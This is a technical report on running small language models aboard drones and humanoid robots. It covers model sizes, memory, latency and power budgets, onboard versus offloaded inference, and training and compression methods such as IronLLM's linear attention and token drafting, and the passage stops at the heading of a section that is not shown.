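# Small language models on board drones and humanoid robots: what they can do and how to assure their safety

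## What small language models do in drones and humanoid robots

A small language model is compact enough to run on the device that uses it. In a drone or humanoid robot, that device is an onboard computer that shares a battery with the motors. Engineers put language models there so that people can give the robot orders in ordinary words, and so that the robot can keep working when it loses its network link. "Small" is relative to the largest current models, which *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) puts at hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters. The paper's own model, built in the robotics team of the Chinese carmaker XPeng, has 654 million.

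The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the learned numbers that make up a neural network. A language model works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. It computes which token is likely to follow the text so far, adds one and repeats, so a long answer takes many passes through the network. The vocabulary also takes up parameters. IronLLM represents each of its about 152,000 possible tokens by 1,024 numbers, for a total of roughly 156 million parameters, or nearly a quarter of the model.

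A vision-language model is a language model with an added network that turns a camera image into vectors, which the language model processes together with the words of a question. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Many VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out while the model computes the next one. Builders usually make a VLA by taking an already trained language or vision-language model and adding a part that produces movements. The part that comes from the language model is called the language backbone.

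Three techniques for shrinking models are common. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Pruning removes parts of a trained network, usually followed by further training to recover lost performance. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger or more specialised one.

A server can hold a far larger model than any robot can, so the case for using a small model on board rests on the limits of the network link between them. In *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) list the link's bandwidth and delay among eight barriers to running foundation models in robots. They also note that builders often use a large model on the server for reasoning and a compressed one on the device for time-critical perception and control. XPeng relies more heavily on the robot's own computing. Its slogan for the humanoid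 IRON is "strong edge, weak cloud", and TechWeb's *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争，小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's November technology day, gives response time, privacy and running costs as the reasons. If the network drops, IRON can still find its way with a map it built on an earlier walk, according to 智东西's *小鹏最新人形机器人来了！今年研发花了30亿，明年1月量产* (2026), another Chinese report on the event.

### One spoken order

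In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) use a humanoid told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a certain place as the running example of their survey of robot learning. A speech recogniser first turns the spoken order into text. Language models can then process the order at two stages, but the stage after those normally doesn't use one.

The first place for a small language model is the planner, which manufacturers call the robot's "brain". It breaks the order into steps (go to the counter, pick up the cup, carry it to the sink), chooses among the robot's skills, and talks with the person if the order was unclear. Some planners work on text alone. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter planner trained in simulated museums and supermarkets, where it receives an observation, outputs the next action, and repeats the cycle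 with an updated observation. Because a text-only planner can't process images, another program has to describe the camera image in words, and the planner bases its plan on that description, including any mistakes.

The second place is the backbone of a VLA. Given "pick up the cup" and the camera images, the VLA produces the movements of arm and hand. In *Helix*, a VLA that the American company Figure built for its humanoids, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model interprets the scene and the instruction several times a second and condenses them into a single vector. An 80-million-parameter network combines that vector with fresh camera images and outputs movement targets at 200 Hz. The larger model also does part of a planner's job, so the first two places can overlap in practice. Only the vector passes from the larger network to the smaller one, so a person or program checking the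 robot's safety has no readable list of steps to inspect.

The fast controller sits below both and keeps a humanoid upright or a drone level. Figure added a learned controller in a later version, and *Introducing Helix 02* gives its size as 10 million parameters. It takes in joint positions and body motion, and sends commands to the actuators a thousand times a second. It has no input for words or camera images. Figure used it to replace 109,504 lines of hand-written C++, so a layer without a language model can still be a neural network. The humanoid project described on Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation* page has a similar division, with NVIDIA's VLA GR00T N1.5 above a separately trained controller that copes with the weight of the boxes the robot carries.

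Drones follow the same pattern with less machinery. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, gave vision-language models sole charge of a drone's decisions. At each step the model receives the user's instruction (say, "go to the white car"), the current camera frame and its own last five actions. It must then return one of four actions:

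- "go", with a point in the image and a distance in metres
- "rotate", with an angle of up to 90 degrees either way
- "think", which holds the drone in place while the model fills in a short plan
- "finished", which declares that the drone has arrived

A rule-based controller converts the chosen action into a target position and limits the length of each step, and ordinary flight software flies the drone. Park and colleagues call this a VLA agent, but in this report's terms the model is closer to a planner, because it outputs a point and a distance and never commands a motor.

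This layering limits some failures but not others. Nonsense output from the language model will not by itself make the drone tumble, because the flight software keeps it level. But the same software will also fly the drone to the wrong car if the model selects it, so a robot's stability is not evidence that its plan is sound.

It also becomes hard to tell which component failed. Gao and colleagues imagine a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the chosen grasp may have been unsuitable, or the right movement may have come too late. These failures look much the same from outside, so an investigator needs records from each component, not just a test of the language model, to tell them apart.

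### Which sizes are in use

Products, research models and announcements are easy to confuse in this field, partly because companies publish them all under similar names. Among humanoid makers, Figure has disclosed the most about model sizes. Helix runs entirely on the robot, with the 7-billion-parameter model on one low-power graphics processor and the 80-million-parameter network on another. VIPS's catalogue entry *Figure Helix (Figure 02)* dates its release to February 2025. About a year later, Figure published the size of Helix 02's balance controller but not the sizes of the two layers above it. Figure's current robot, Figure 03, and the humanoid made by the Chinese firm AGIBOT have both entered mass production, according to Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI powered robot enters mass production in China*. Tesla's Optimus has not entered mass production.

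Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device is a VLA that runs without a network connection. Grover and colleagues say it runs entirely on board and controls two-armed manipulation, but they don't give its parameter count.

XPeng has published a language model with under a billion parameters, IronLLM, and is about to manufacture a humanoid robot, IRON, but it has not said that the model runs on the robot. Yang and colleagues measured their model's speed on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. They list "robot-side deployment" as future work, along with tests on embodied tasks, on production-grade onboard hardware, and of safety and robustness. In its release on the robot, XPENG (2026) mentions only a "foundation model for physical AI" on three onboard chips and does not give the model's size. TechWeb reports that the robot's conversational model is called IRON VLM, which takes in images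 and sound, whereas IronLLM handles only text. IRON VLM may well contain a model related to IronLLM, but at present that is a guess.

Athena-Brain-8B, a rival candidate, appears to come from the same company, since the contact address on Li and colleagues' report belongs to XPeng. It is more than twelve times the size of IronLLM. Its simulated museums and supermarkets resemble the settings for IRON's first planned jobs, which are guided tours, help for shoppers and accompanying patrols, but the resemblance is only suggestive. Li and colleagues describe onboard use as a design target, and they measure efficiency by the length of the model's answers because actual speed depends on the hardware.

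IRON is not yet a product. In September XPeng planned to start mass production by the end of 2026. TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026) now gives January 2027, with the external launch in the second quarter. The robot is due to start work in XPeng's own showrooms before that launch. According to 智东西, its abilities are still mostly those of a guide, as its hands cannot use many tools yet and it cannot work outdoors in the rain. Guiding is a fairly forgiving first job for the language model, though the robot will be walking among customers while it talks.

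XPeng has already shipped a distilled model to customers, but in cars. TechWeb reports that the company began sending a reduced version of its driving vision-language-action (VLA) model to one group of vehicles in September 2026, and that a version for a different chip is due to follow from December. TechWeb gives no parameter count for either version.

For drones, the firmest evidence comes from research. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model called Cosmos3-Edge to pilot a drone and flew it on a real aircraft. It has 2 billion parameters, the smallest size they tested. A model that size might fit on an onboard computer, but they measured its published reaction time on an L40S, a server graphics card, not on an onboard computer.

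Two VLAs from outside these companies are common reference points. Hugging Face's SmolVLA has about 450 million parameters, including its vision and action parts. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 has 3.37 billion, including 2.34 billion in its language part.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Job in the robot | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | June 2025 | about 0.45 billion in all | complete VLA | research model |
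| IronLLM-0.6B | 2026 | 0.65 billion, text only | planner or conversation | research; use on robots is future work |
| Cosmos3-Edge | 2026 | 2 billion | drone's decision maker | research, with real flights |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | 3.37 billion, of which 2.34 billion language | complete VLA | research model |
| Helix | February 2025 | 7 billion plus 0.08 billion | VLA for a humanoid's upper body | ran onboard Figure's robots; since succeeded by Helix 02 |
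| Athena-Brain-8B | July 2026 | 8 billion, text only | planner | research; onboard use is a target |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device | 2025 | no figure | VLA for two arms | runs onboard |
| IRON's onboard models | November 2026 | no figure | planning, conversation, movement | announced; showroom work planned for early 2027 |

### Are sub-billion models increasingly used?

The evidence does not establish that language models with fewer than a billion parameters are increasingly used in robots, although people who write about robots often assume so. Developers do build models of this size with devices in mind. Yang and colleagues compared IronLLM with Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3.5-0.8B, two general-purpose models from the Chinese Qwen family. SmolVLA shows that a complete VLA can fit in less than half a billion parameters. But showing that use is increasing would require data on working robots over time,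 and the announcements from Figure and XPeng contain no such numbers. The language-bearing model on Figure's humanoids is larger, at a disclosed 7 billion parameters.

Some of the confusion about model size comes from counting different parts of a robot's system. Helix contains a network of 80 million parameters and Helix 02 one of 10 million. People who count these networks will find sub-billion-parameter models in every Figure robot, but neither network is a language model. The opposite mistake is to treat the language model's size as the size of the whole system. IronLLM, with 654 million parameters, only takes in and produces text, so a robot built around it would still need separate networks to see and move.

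A robot's language backbone can have fewer than a billion parameters even when its whole model has well over a billion. If π0.5 has 3.37 billion parameters and 2.34 billion of them are language, about 1.03 billion belong to everything else. Replacing the language part with one the size of IronLLM would still give a total of around 1.7 billion, though nobody has shown that such a hybrid would work. SmolVLA stays under a billion because its designers kept the vision and action parts small too. Memory use depends on the whole model, while the language part matters more for what the robot can understand.

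Meanwhile, onboard computers are becoming more powerful. XPeng said its Turing chip can run models of 30 billion parameters locally, in a release carried by AAP as *XPENG Unveils AI Tech Tree Strategy Upgrade to Reshape Future Mobility*, and its IRON robot carries three of these chips. That claim doesn't establish how fast such a model would run or whether XPeng intends to put one in the robot. Still, a company with that much computing power on board has little need to stop at 0.65 billion parameters to save space. At the cheaper end, NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano 2, a small computer module for robots and drones, has more computing power and memory bandwidth than its predecessor, according to Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones* (2026).

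Builders also have a reason to use the extra room. Results for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a VLA from July 2026, kept improving as the model and its training data grew, and versions that were stronger after the first phase of training also did better on real robots in unfamiliar surroundings. In drone tests by Park and colleagues, success rose with size within one model family. The frontier models were the most successful overall, but they lost moving targets because they answered too slowly. Reaction time is therefore at least as strong a reason to use small models as memory is.

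These pressures seem to be pushing models toward the low billions of parameters. OpenVLA, a widely used research VLA with 7 billion parameters, needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, which Grover and colleagues consider at or beyond the practical limit of a mid-range robot computer. The Spanish company Multiverse Computing has shrunk π0.5 into its Ash models, which are about 60% smaller, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026). If that percentage refers to parameters and applies to the 3.37-billion version, the Ash models have about 1.35 billion, so even a model made specifically to fit a small onboard computer would have more than a billion parameters.

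Both Ash models ran on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, where the original model ran out of memory at full precision. Multiverse's developers say the team behind PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, had run the original on the same board with different software and settings. Whether a model fits on a robot therefore depends on the software used to run it as well as its parameter count.

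## Working out the power, latency and memory budget

A few lines of arithmetic can rule out a model before anyone buys the hardware. The formulas below give the least memory a model could need and the fastest it could run. Measurements on real robot computers are worse, sometimes several times worse, so a model that passes these checks may still be too large or too slow.

### Memory

The parameters take up:

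memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

IronLLM's 654 million parameters therefore need 1.31 GB at 16 bits each, or 0.33 GB at 4 bits.

A language model also needs a cache. For every token in its context, each layer of the network stores two vectors, the "key" and the "value", which saves recomputing them for every later token. The cache grows in proportion to the context:

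cache in bytes = 2 × layers × numbers per vector × bytes per number × tokens in context

An illustrative model of about IronLLM's size might have 28 layers, key and value vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and 2 bytes per number. Each token would then add about 115 kilobytes to the key-value cache. A planner's context could easily reach 4,000 tokens once it holds a list of the robot's skills, a description of the scene and some conversation. At that length the cache would take 0.46 GB, more than the 4-bit parameters. Quantizing the parameters does not shrink the cache, but the engineer can quantize the cache too.

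A running program needs working space in addition to the memory the formula gives. *SPAR* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured 7.6 GB for the unpruned VLA π0.5 on a Jetson AGX Orin, one of NVIDIA's computers for robots, while the formula gives 6.7 GB at 16 bits. The gap tends to be wider for 4-bit models, because they usually keep some parts, such as the vocabulary table, at higher precision. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured a peak of 3.89 GB for a 4-bit model with 4 billion parameters, almost double the 2 GB the formula gives.

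### The ceiling on tokens per second

To produce one token, the processor has to read nearly all the parameters from memory, and the cache as well. A server can spread that reading over many users' requests. A robot has only its own, so:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

NVIDIA gives the Jetson Orin Nano Super, the small board that ran the Ash models, a bandwidth of 102 GB per second. For a model with IronLLM's parameter count and the illustrative cache above, the ceilings are:

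| Bits per parameter | Almost empty context | 4,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 78 tokens/s | 58 tokens/s |
| 4 | 312 tokens/s | 130 tokens/s |

At 78 tokens per second, a 50-token reply takes about two thirds of a second. By this estimate, a sub-billion model is comfortably fast even on a cheap board.

The formula applies only to writing an answer. When a model takes in a prompt, the processor handles all the tokens together, so it loads the parameters once for all of them and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2027) puts the point where the limit changes from memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed at about 164 arithmetic operations per byte read on an RTX 4090 graphics card. Writing one token at 16 bits takes about one operation per byte, since each two-byte parameter needs a multiplication and an addition. Taking in 200 tokens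 together takes about 200 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth therefore still limits how fast a model takes in a one-line order, while arithmetic speed limits how fast it takes in a camera image, which usually becomes hundreds of tokens. More bandwidth would speed up a planner that writes long answers but would help much less with a model that spends its time processing images.

### A planner far below its ceiling

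Xu and colleagues trained small language models to write robot plans and ran them at 4 bits on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful board than the Nano. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, produced 4.3 tokens per second while the board drew 17.85 W. The median plan took 18.3 seconds, and one plan in ten took longer than 23.5 seconds.

Memory bandwidth can't be the reason. Even if the processor had to read all 3.89 GB of peak memory for every token, and the board had only the Nano's 102 GB per second (it has more), it could still generate up to 26 tokens per second. At that rate, a typical plan of about 79 tokens would take three seconds.

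The results for the other models also rule bandwidth out. Llama-8B has twice the parameters of Qwen3-4B and ran faster. And on an RTX 4080, a desktop card with enough bandwidth for well over a hundred tokens per second, Qwen3-4B managed 11.7. The speeds make more sense next to the number of layers in each model:

| Model | Layers | Peak memory on the Jetson | Time per token on the Jetson | Time per layer, Jetson | Time per layer, RTX 4080 |
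|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 32 | 6.06 GB | 200 ms | 6.2 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 3.89 GB | 233 ms | 6.5 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 11.50 GB | 282 ms | 7.0 ms | 2.6 ms |

Time per token depends closely on the number of layers and hardly at all on memory use. Fixed overhead would explain this if it took up most of the time. For each layer, the software starts a series of small operations on the graphics processor. With only one token to process, each operation finishes almost at once, and the processor waits for the next. Xu and colleagues also loaded their models with bitsandbytes, a common library for 4-bit models, which saves memory but adds steps because it unpacks the stored numbers to higher precision before multiplying them. This explanation is inferred from the published totals, and the paper did not measure it.

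If this is right, a smaller model will run little faster in this kind of software unless it also has fewer layers. At 6.5 ms per layer, a 28-layer model of IronLLM's size would generate five to six tokens per second on the AGX Orin, compared with a ceiling of 312 tokens per second for the much weaker Nano.

Better software can recover part of the loss. *Embodied.cpp* (2026) describes a C++ program that ran five robot models 1.05 to 2.7 times as fast as the usual Python versions, with 7% to 77% less graphics memory. Some of the memory saving may come from quantization, since the comparison mixes versions with different numbers of bits. Because the speed-up varied so widely, engineers can't rely on someone else's figure and have to time their own model on the software and board they plan to use.

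### Actions per second

A VLA that outputs action chunks needs a different calculation:

actions per second = actions used from each chunk ÷ inference time

Jung and colleagues give a control period of about 33 ms, or 30 actions per second, for tasks in which the robot touches and pushes things. The four VLAs they timed took between 304 and 2,603 ms per inference on the AGX Orin. All four are far too slow to run a new inference for every action, so they depend on producing actions in chunks. The version of π0.5 in that study outputs ten actions at a time. At the 295 ms per inference that Zheng and colleagues measured for the unpruned model, this gives 34 actions per second, just above the 30 needed.

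A longer chunk improves this number but doesn't make the robot react any sooner. If the robot computes the next chunk while it carries out the current one, the tenth action starts almost 0.6 seconds after the camera took the picture it is based on. Jung and colleagues call this delay "observation staleness" and ran 43,200 simulated episodes to measure its effect. Starting the next inference earlier made the robots up to 3.9 times as fast, but in the worst case the success rate fell by 56 percentage points. A robot arm can instead stay still during each inference, but a drone in forward flight can't.

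Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, measured the effect on a real pair of arms. They fine-tuned π0.5 to pass a roll of tape from one arm to the other and put it in a box, and repeated the task twenty times on each computer:

| Computer | Time per chunk | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A100, a server graphics processor reached over a fast network | about 60 ms | 80% |
| Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's most powerful robot computer | 144 ms | 80% |
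| Jetson AGX Orin | 440 ms | 30% |

The model was the same in every row. The robot used 20 actions from each chunk, so even the AGX Orin nominally supplied 45 actions per second. But the queue of actions ran out before the next chunk arrived, and the arms moved in jerks. Most failures occurred when the robot picked up the tape or handed it over, where an error of a few centimetres is enough to cause a failure. The budget therefore needs a limit on delay as well as an adequate average rate. Pohland and colleagues had expected to need 100 to 200 ms from image to action.

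The same model took 295 ms on an AGX Orin in one study and 440 ms in the other. Zheng and colleagues used TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for speeding up trained networks, which probably explains much of the difference. The number of cameras and the version of the board may also have contributed.

### What pruning the language part can save

If a VLA is too slow, its language backbone is the obvious place to cut, but Zheng and colleagues saved less time per parameter as they made π0.5's backbone smaller. Cutting it from 2.34 billion parameters to 0.82 billion reduced inference time from 295 to 171 ms, saving 82 ms per billion parameters removed. Cutting it further to 0.09 billion reduced the time only to 149 ms, saving 30 ms per billion.

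By that point there is hardly any language model left to remove. The other 1.03 billion parameters, which process the images and produce the movements, must account for nearly all of the 149 ms. The movement part has only about 300 million parameters, but according to Jung and colleagues it runs ten times per chunk to refine what began as random numbers. At 16 bits per parameter, ten runs require reading 6 GB, as much as one pass through a model with 3 billion parameters. The pruning also left the number of layers and image tokens unchanged, so the processor still works through the same sequence of steps, with smaller matrices. To get below 149 ms, an engineer would have to reduce something else, such as the number of refinement runs or image tokens.

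The last stage of pruning still saves memory, reducing use from 4.4 to 2.8 GB. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else must fit on the board and how much the pruning reduces the robot's success under changed conditions.

### From delay to distance

The simplest way to judge a delay on a drone is to multiply it by the drone's speed. At 5 m/s, a drone flies 0.75 m on old information during a 150 ms delay. It would fly 2.2 m during the unpruned π0.5's 440 ms delay, and 13 m during the delay of the slowest model timed by Jung and colleagues. Taking 18.3 seconds to produce a plan corresponds to 91 m of flight, so a planner like Qwen3-4B can set the next destination but should not steer.

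In the worst case, an obstacle appears just after the camera has taken its picture. The drone then has to finish processing that picture before it starts on one that can show the obstacle. This nearly doubles the distance it travels before it can react, to 1.5 m at 150 ms. A drone that slows at 5 m/s² needs another 2.5 m to stop from 5 m/s, and the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

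Occasional long delays can also cause a crash, even when the average delay is short. Pohland and colleagues sent a wheeled robot round a corner towards an obstacle that was missing from its map. The program that updates the map contains no language model and needs little memory. The robot avoided the obstacle in every run on the larger boards, but in only 70% of runs on a Jetson Orin Nano. The Nano's average update was about as quick as the others', but its slowest updates took up to half a second, and the robot failed because it detected the obstacle too late. A latency budget should therefore use the slowest inferences in a long test, and battery calculations should use the average.

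### From watts to flight time

Hovering takes power continuously, so flight time is roughly battery energy divided by total power. An illustrative drone that needs 250 W to hover can stay up for 24 minutes on a 100 Wh battery. Adding a computer that draws 25 W reduces that to just under 22 minutes.

Carrying the computer can take more power than running it. In standard rotor physics, the power needed to hover is proportional to mass^1.5. Suppose the illustrative drone weighs 2 kg without the computer, and the board with its heat sink and mounting adds 200 g. Hovering then takes 288 W, and the flight lasts under 21 minutes with the computer off. Running the computer at 25 W shortens the flight to about 19 minutes.

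A slow model also drains the battery by keeping the drone hovering while it waits for a plan. Xu and colleagues measured about 316 joules per plan for Qwen3-4B on the AGX Orin. If the illustrative drone hovers for the 18.3 seconds the plan takes, its rotors use about 4,600 joules, more than fourteen times as much. So if a drone has to hover while the model plans, a faster computer may well extend the flight even if it draws more power.

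Newer boards improve the trade-off between speed and power somewhat. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that the Jetson Orin Nano 2 runs models twice as fast as its predecessor, or uses 40% less power at the same speed. JetsonHacks' *Jetson Orin Nano 2* (2026) reports that work that used to take 25 W now takes 15 W, and that the module can now draw up to 40 W. On the illustrative drone, saving 10 W adds less than a minute of flight. Using the full 40 W for speed would shorten the flight by about one minute compared with the old 25 W. For most drones, the extra speed looks more useful than the power saving, provided that the airframe can get rid of the heat.

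### Heat and shared memory

Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and a chip that gets too hot lowers its own clock speed. Grover and colleagues describe two ways robot models can cause this. Image processing produces bursts of work that can dominate the power budget of a board without a fan, and models that refine their movements in repeated runs keep the processor busy for long stretches. If a model takes 150 ms on a cool board and 225 ms after ten minutes in the sun, the distance the drone flies while the model runs grows from 0.75 m to 1.1 m. Timing tests therefore have to run until the temperature levels off, inside the closed housing and in the hottest weather the robot will work in.

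Engineers can also lower clock speeds on purpose to save energy. Jung and colleagues found that a well-chosen lower clock speed for the graphics processor saved 24–32% of the energy per inference on the AGX Orin, but only 1–4% on the newer Thor. Slowing the memory saved no energy on either board.

On Jetson boards, the GPU and CPU share memory, so the model must fit in memory alongside the operating system, the camera software and the maps. Pohland and colleagues calculated that a full set of programs for a robot that moves around, plans and handles objects needs about 50 GB, which is more than the 32 GB version of the AGX Orin can hold. Loading each program only when the robot needs it would take many seconds per swap, which is too long for a robot in motion.

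A drone can run on much less memory. The mapping and navigation programs in that study used about 2 GB. On an 8 GB Orin Nano, that would leave 4.5 GB for models, assuming the operating system and cameras take 1.5 GB. A 4-bit model of IronLLM's size fits easily, even with a long context. Qwen3-4B, at 3.89 GB, also fits but would leave no room for a VLA.

Programs on the same board also compete for bandwidth. Grover and colleagues warn that camera data and model parameters travel over the same memory channels, and that the resulting delays can make a controller miss its deadline. If the sensors and maps take a quarter of the Nano's bandwidth, the 78 tokens per second in the table above fall to 58. Sharing the graphics processor can slow a model even more. On the A100, Pohland and colleagues ran π0.5 together with a program that builds a labelled map of the surroundings. π0.5's inference time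 rose by 75% when the programs took turns and by 230% when they ran side by side without limits. A model's latency can therefore be much higher on the robot than when it is timed alone on the same board.

### The case for computing off the robot

Moving the heavy computing off the robot eases all these limits. *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics*, a September 2026 post from Microsoft Research, argues that doing so can improve task success and efficiency and make more advanced models usable. The post relies on measurements by Pohland and colleagues, which support the argument with some conditions.

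How much a server improves success depends on the onboard computer it replaces. In the tape task, moving from the AGX Orin to the server raised success from 30% to 80%, with twenty attempts on each, enough to take the difference seriously. But the Jetson Thor also reached 80% without any network, so the server had no advantage over the stronger onboard computer on this task. A server could also let robots use models that are too demanding for any current onboard computer. DreamZero, which predicts the robot's movements along with video of what will happen, needed more than 120 GB of memory and took 19 seconds per inference on the Thor. Even the A100 took six seconds, and the model needs each inference to take less than one.

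Battery life is a stronger argument, at least for wheeled robots. Stretch 3, a mobile robot with one arm, has a 216 Wh battery, and its motors and sensors draw about 30 W. With a 6 W computer that only relays data, it would run for six hours. Pohland and colleagues estimate that a large onboard computer drains the battery up to 160% faster, which could cut the runtime to about 2.3 hours. A drone gains proportionally less from a lower-power computer because its rotors use most of the power.

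Fleets can also share a server. The A100 computed action chunks for four robots at once in 158 ms, only slightly longer than a Thor needs for one. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues of NVIDIA (2026) report that their system for sharing servers among robots raised factory productivity by up to 12 times. But they compared it with servers dedicated to particular jobs, so the figure doesn't show an advantage over onboard computing.

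Against these gains stands the time the data spend on the network. Offloading is faster only if:

network delay, there and back < onboard inference time − server inference time

For π0.5, the A100 is faster than the AGX Orin as long as the network takes less than 380 ms, and faster than the Thor as long as it takes less than 84 ms. In tests, Wi-Fi took a few milliseconds on an idle network and tens of milliseconds on a busy one, so the advantage over the Thor could disappear in a crowded building. Pohland and colleagues ran π0.5 on a slower server and added an average delay of 10 ms each way, with large variations. The success rate fell from 80% to 70%. If they again made twenty attempts, that is two fewer successes, which could be chance. Under the same kind of delay, the rate of avoiding the hidden obstacle fell from 100% to 80%.

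The network must also carry the camera images. Three cameras at a modest 640 × 480 needed about 100 megabits per second to send video without loss, so a few dozen robots could fill a local network. Lossy compression reduced this to 12 or 6.5 megabits per second, but the lower image quality cut accuracy by up to nearly 20% across object handling and mapping.

SemiAnalysis' *Where Does a Robot Think* predicts that companies will settle on a mix of onboard and remote computing, but acknowledges that the cloud is not an option where the connection is poor. Delivery and inspection drones often work in such places.

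If the link fails completely, the robot has only the actions already in its queue. A full chunk of 50 actions, at 30 per second, lasts 1.7 seconds, in which a drone at 5 m/s travels more than 8 m without responding to anything new. After that it needs an onboard fallback with its own share of memory and power. This weakens the battery estimate for Stretch 3, which assumed that the large computer had been removed. A robot that must finish its task without a link still has to carry a computer able to run the task's model, and saves only the power that the computer doesn't use while the link is up. A robot that may simply stop, or a drone that may land, needs far less on board. The designer therefore has to decide what the robot must still do after losing the link before working out how large a model it should carry.

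## Making a small model fit for the robot's tasks

Once the budget has set a size limit, an engineer can train a small model from scratch, distil a larger one, or compress an existing one. Most projects combine these methods. IronLLM's developers trained it from scratch and then distilled several specialist models into it, and anyone who puts it on a robot will probably also quantize it. Each step can remove an ability while barely changing the usual test scores.

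### Training from scratch

Yang and colleagues trained IronLLM on 6.2 trillion tokens selected from a pool of nearly 20 trillion. IronLLM's training set is about a sixth the size of Qwen3's, but it still contains about 9,500 tokens per parameter. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 2.4 × 10²² in total. A cluster of 256 A100 processors running at 40% of their peak speed would need roughly nine days, not counting the many trial runs the developers made to find a good mixture of data.

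The first 4.2 trillion training tokens came mostly from general web pages, while the last two trillion included a larger share of mathematics, code and synthetic question-and-answer text. The developers held back specialised documents such as research papers at first because, in their experiments, a small model had difficulty learning from them that early. They then trained the model on another 63 billion tokens to extend its context from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens.

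The IronLLM paper lists web text, books, academic papers, mathematics and code among the model's training sources, but no robot plans or sensor data. A planner built on IronLLM would therefore start with whatever the filtered text contained about warehouses, tools or flying. General knowledge tests are too broad to reveal a gap in one trade's vocabulary, so it is better to list the objects, places and terms that come up in the robot's job and question the model about each before any fine-tuning.

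Scores can also be too high, because test questions sometimes get into the training data. When Yang and colleagues removed the test questions that overlapped with their training data, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.6 to 76.9. Most other scores also changed by less than 2.5 points. Robot developers can avoid the problem by writing their own test tasks and keeping them private.

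### Keeping the speed steady over long texts

In an ordinary attention layer, the network compares each new token with every earlier one, which is why the cache grows with the context. IronLLM has only six such full-attention layers. Its other 18 use linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a table of numbers, S, whose size never changes. For each token, the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, and updates the table:

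S_new = α · S_old · (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ

output = S_new · q

Here I is the identity matrix, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each token. A low α makes old content fade, and β sets how strongly the layer writes the new value. Before the new value is written, the term with k kᵀ erases some of what the table held under the same key.

Each full-attention layer stores two vectors of 512 numbers per token, so the cache grows by about 12 kilobytes per token, compared with 115 kilobytes for the illustrative model in the budget calculations. At 4,000 tokens, the cache takes 49 MB instead of 460 MB. On the Jetson Orin Nano Super, this would raise the maximum speed of a 4-bit model with that much context from 130 to about 260 tokens per second.

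Yang and colleagues measured the effect on a desktop RTX 4090 while each model wrote 32,000 tokens. IronLLM slowed from 460 tokens per second near the start to 377 at the end. Qwen3-0.6B, which has full attention in every layer, slowed from 476 to 166. Robots rarely write outputs this long, and the design is no faster for short exchanges, but it helps a planner that keeps a long record of observations in its context.

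A table of fixed size can lose detail. An order from the start of a shift, such as "stay out of the east wing", competes for space with thousands of later tokens, and only the six full-attention layers can look it up exactly. IronLLM scores 87.7 on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, but this is an average over lengths from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so the score could be lower for the longest texts. The developers found that retrieval and counting were hard to teach with natural long documents alone, so they added synthetic exercises for both. An engineer can test a robot's planner for this loss of detail by inserting a restriction at different depths in a realistic log and counting how often the plans violate it.

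A variant called IronLLM-0.6B-Light replaces several operations with simpler ones that should work better after quantization. At 16 bits on the desktop card, it is only 4–5% faster than the original model. It scores 31.7 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, compared with 46.3 for the original. The variant might be more useful when quantized and run on an onboard chip, but the published timings don't include that case.

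### Drafting several tokens at once

Drafting lets a model generate several tokens each time it reads its parameters from memory. In IronLLM, an add-on of 20 million parameters proposes up to three further tokens, and the main model checks all of them in one pass. The main model discards the draft from the first token that differs from what it would have generated itself, so this version of drafting doesn't change the output.

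The speed gain from drafting tokens depends on how predictable the text is. With three drafted tokens, speed on the desktop card rose from 460 to 678 tokens per second on mathematics problems (1.48 times) and to 629 on code. The model ran 1.17 times as fast on ordinary conversation and 1.04 times as fast on instructions with strict formatting rules. Drafting a single token made the model slower, because drafting took more time than it saved.

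Exact checking is awkward with linear attention because the table S mixes all earlier tokens together. The program can't just cut off the rejected tokens, so it has to save a copy of the table or recompute it. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a tiny network of 2.1 million parameters that estimates whether the main model would accept a draft token and, if so, keeps it without checking it against the main model.

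On GSM8K, 96.7% of the tokens accepted this way matched what the main model would have written, but the score still fell from 78.6 to 66.3. About half of all tokens were drafts, so an answer of average length (139 tokens in the speed test on those problems) would contain two or three that differed, and one wrong digit can spoil a calculation. The score on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed this loss of accuracy. In a flight plan, the wrong token might be a digit in an altitude or "left" instead of "right". A better test is to run the same orders with and without the shortcut and compare the finished plans, because a high rate of matching tokens is weak evidence that the plans will match.

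### Leaving out the thinking mode
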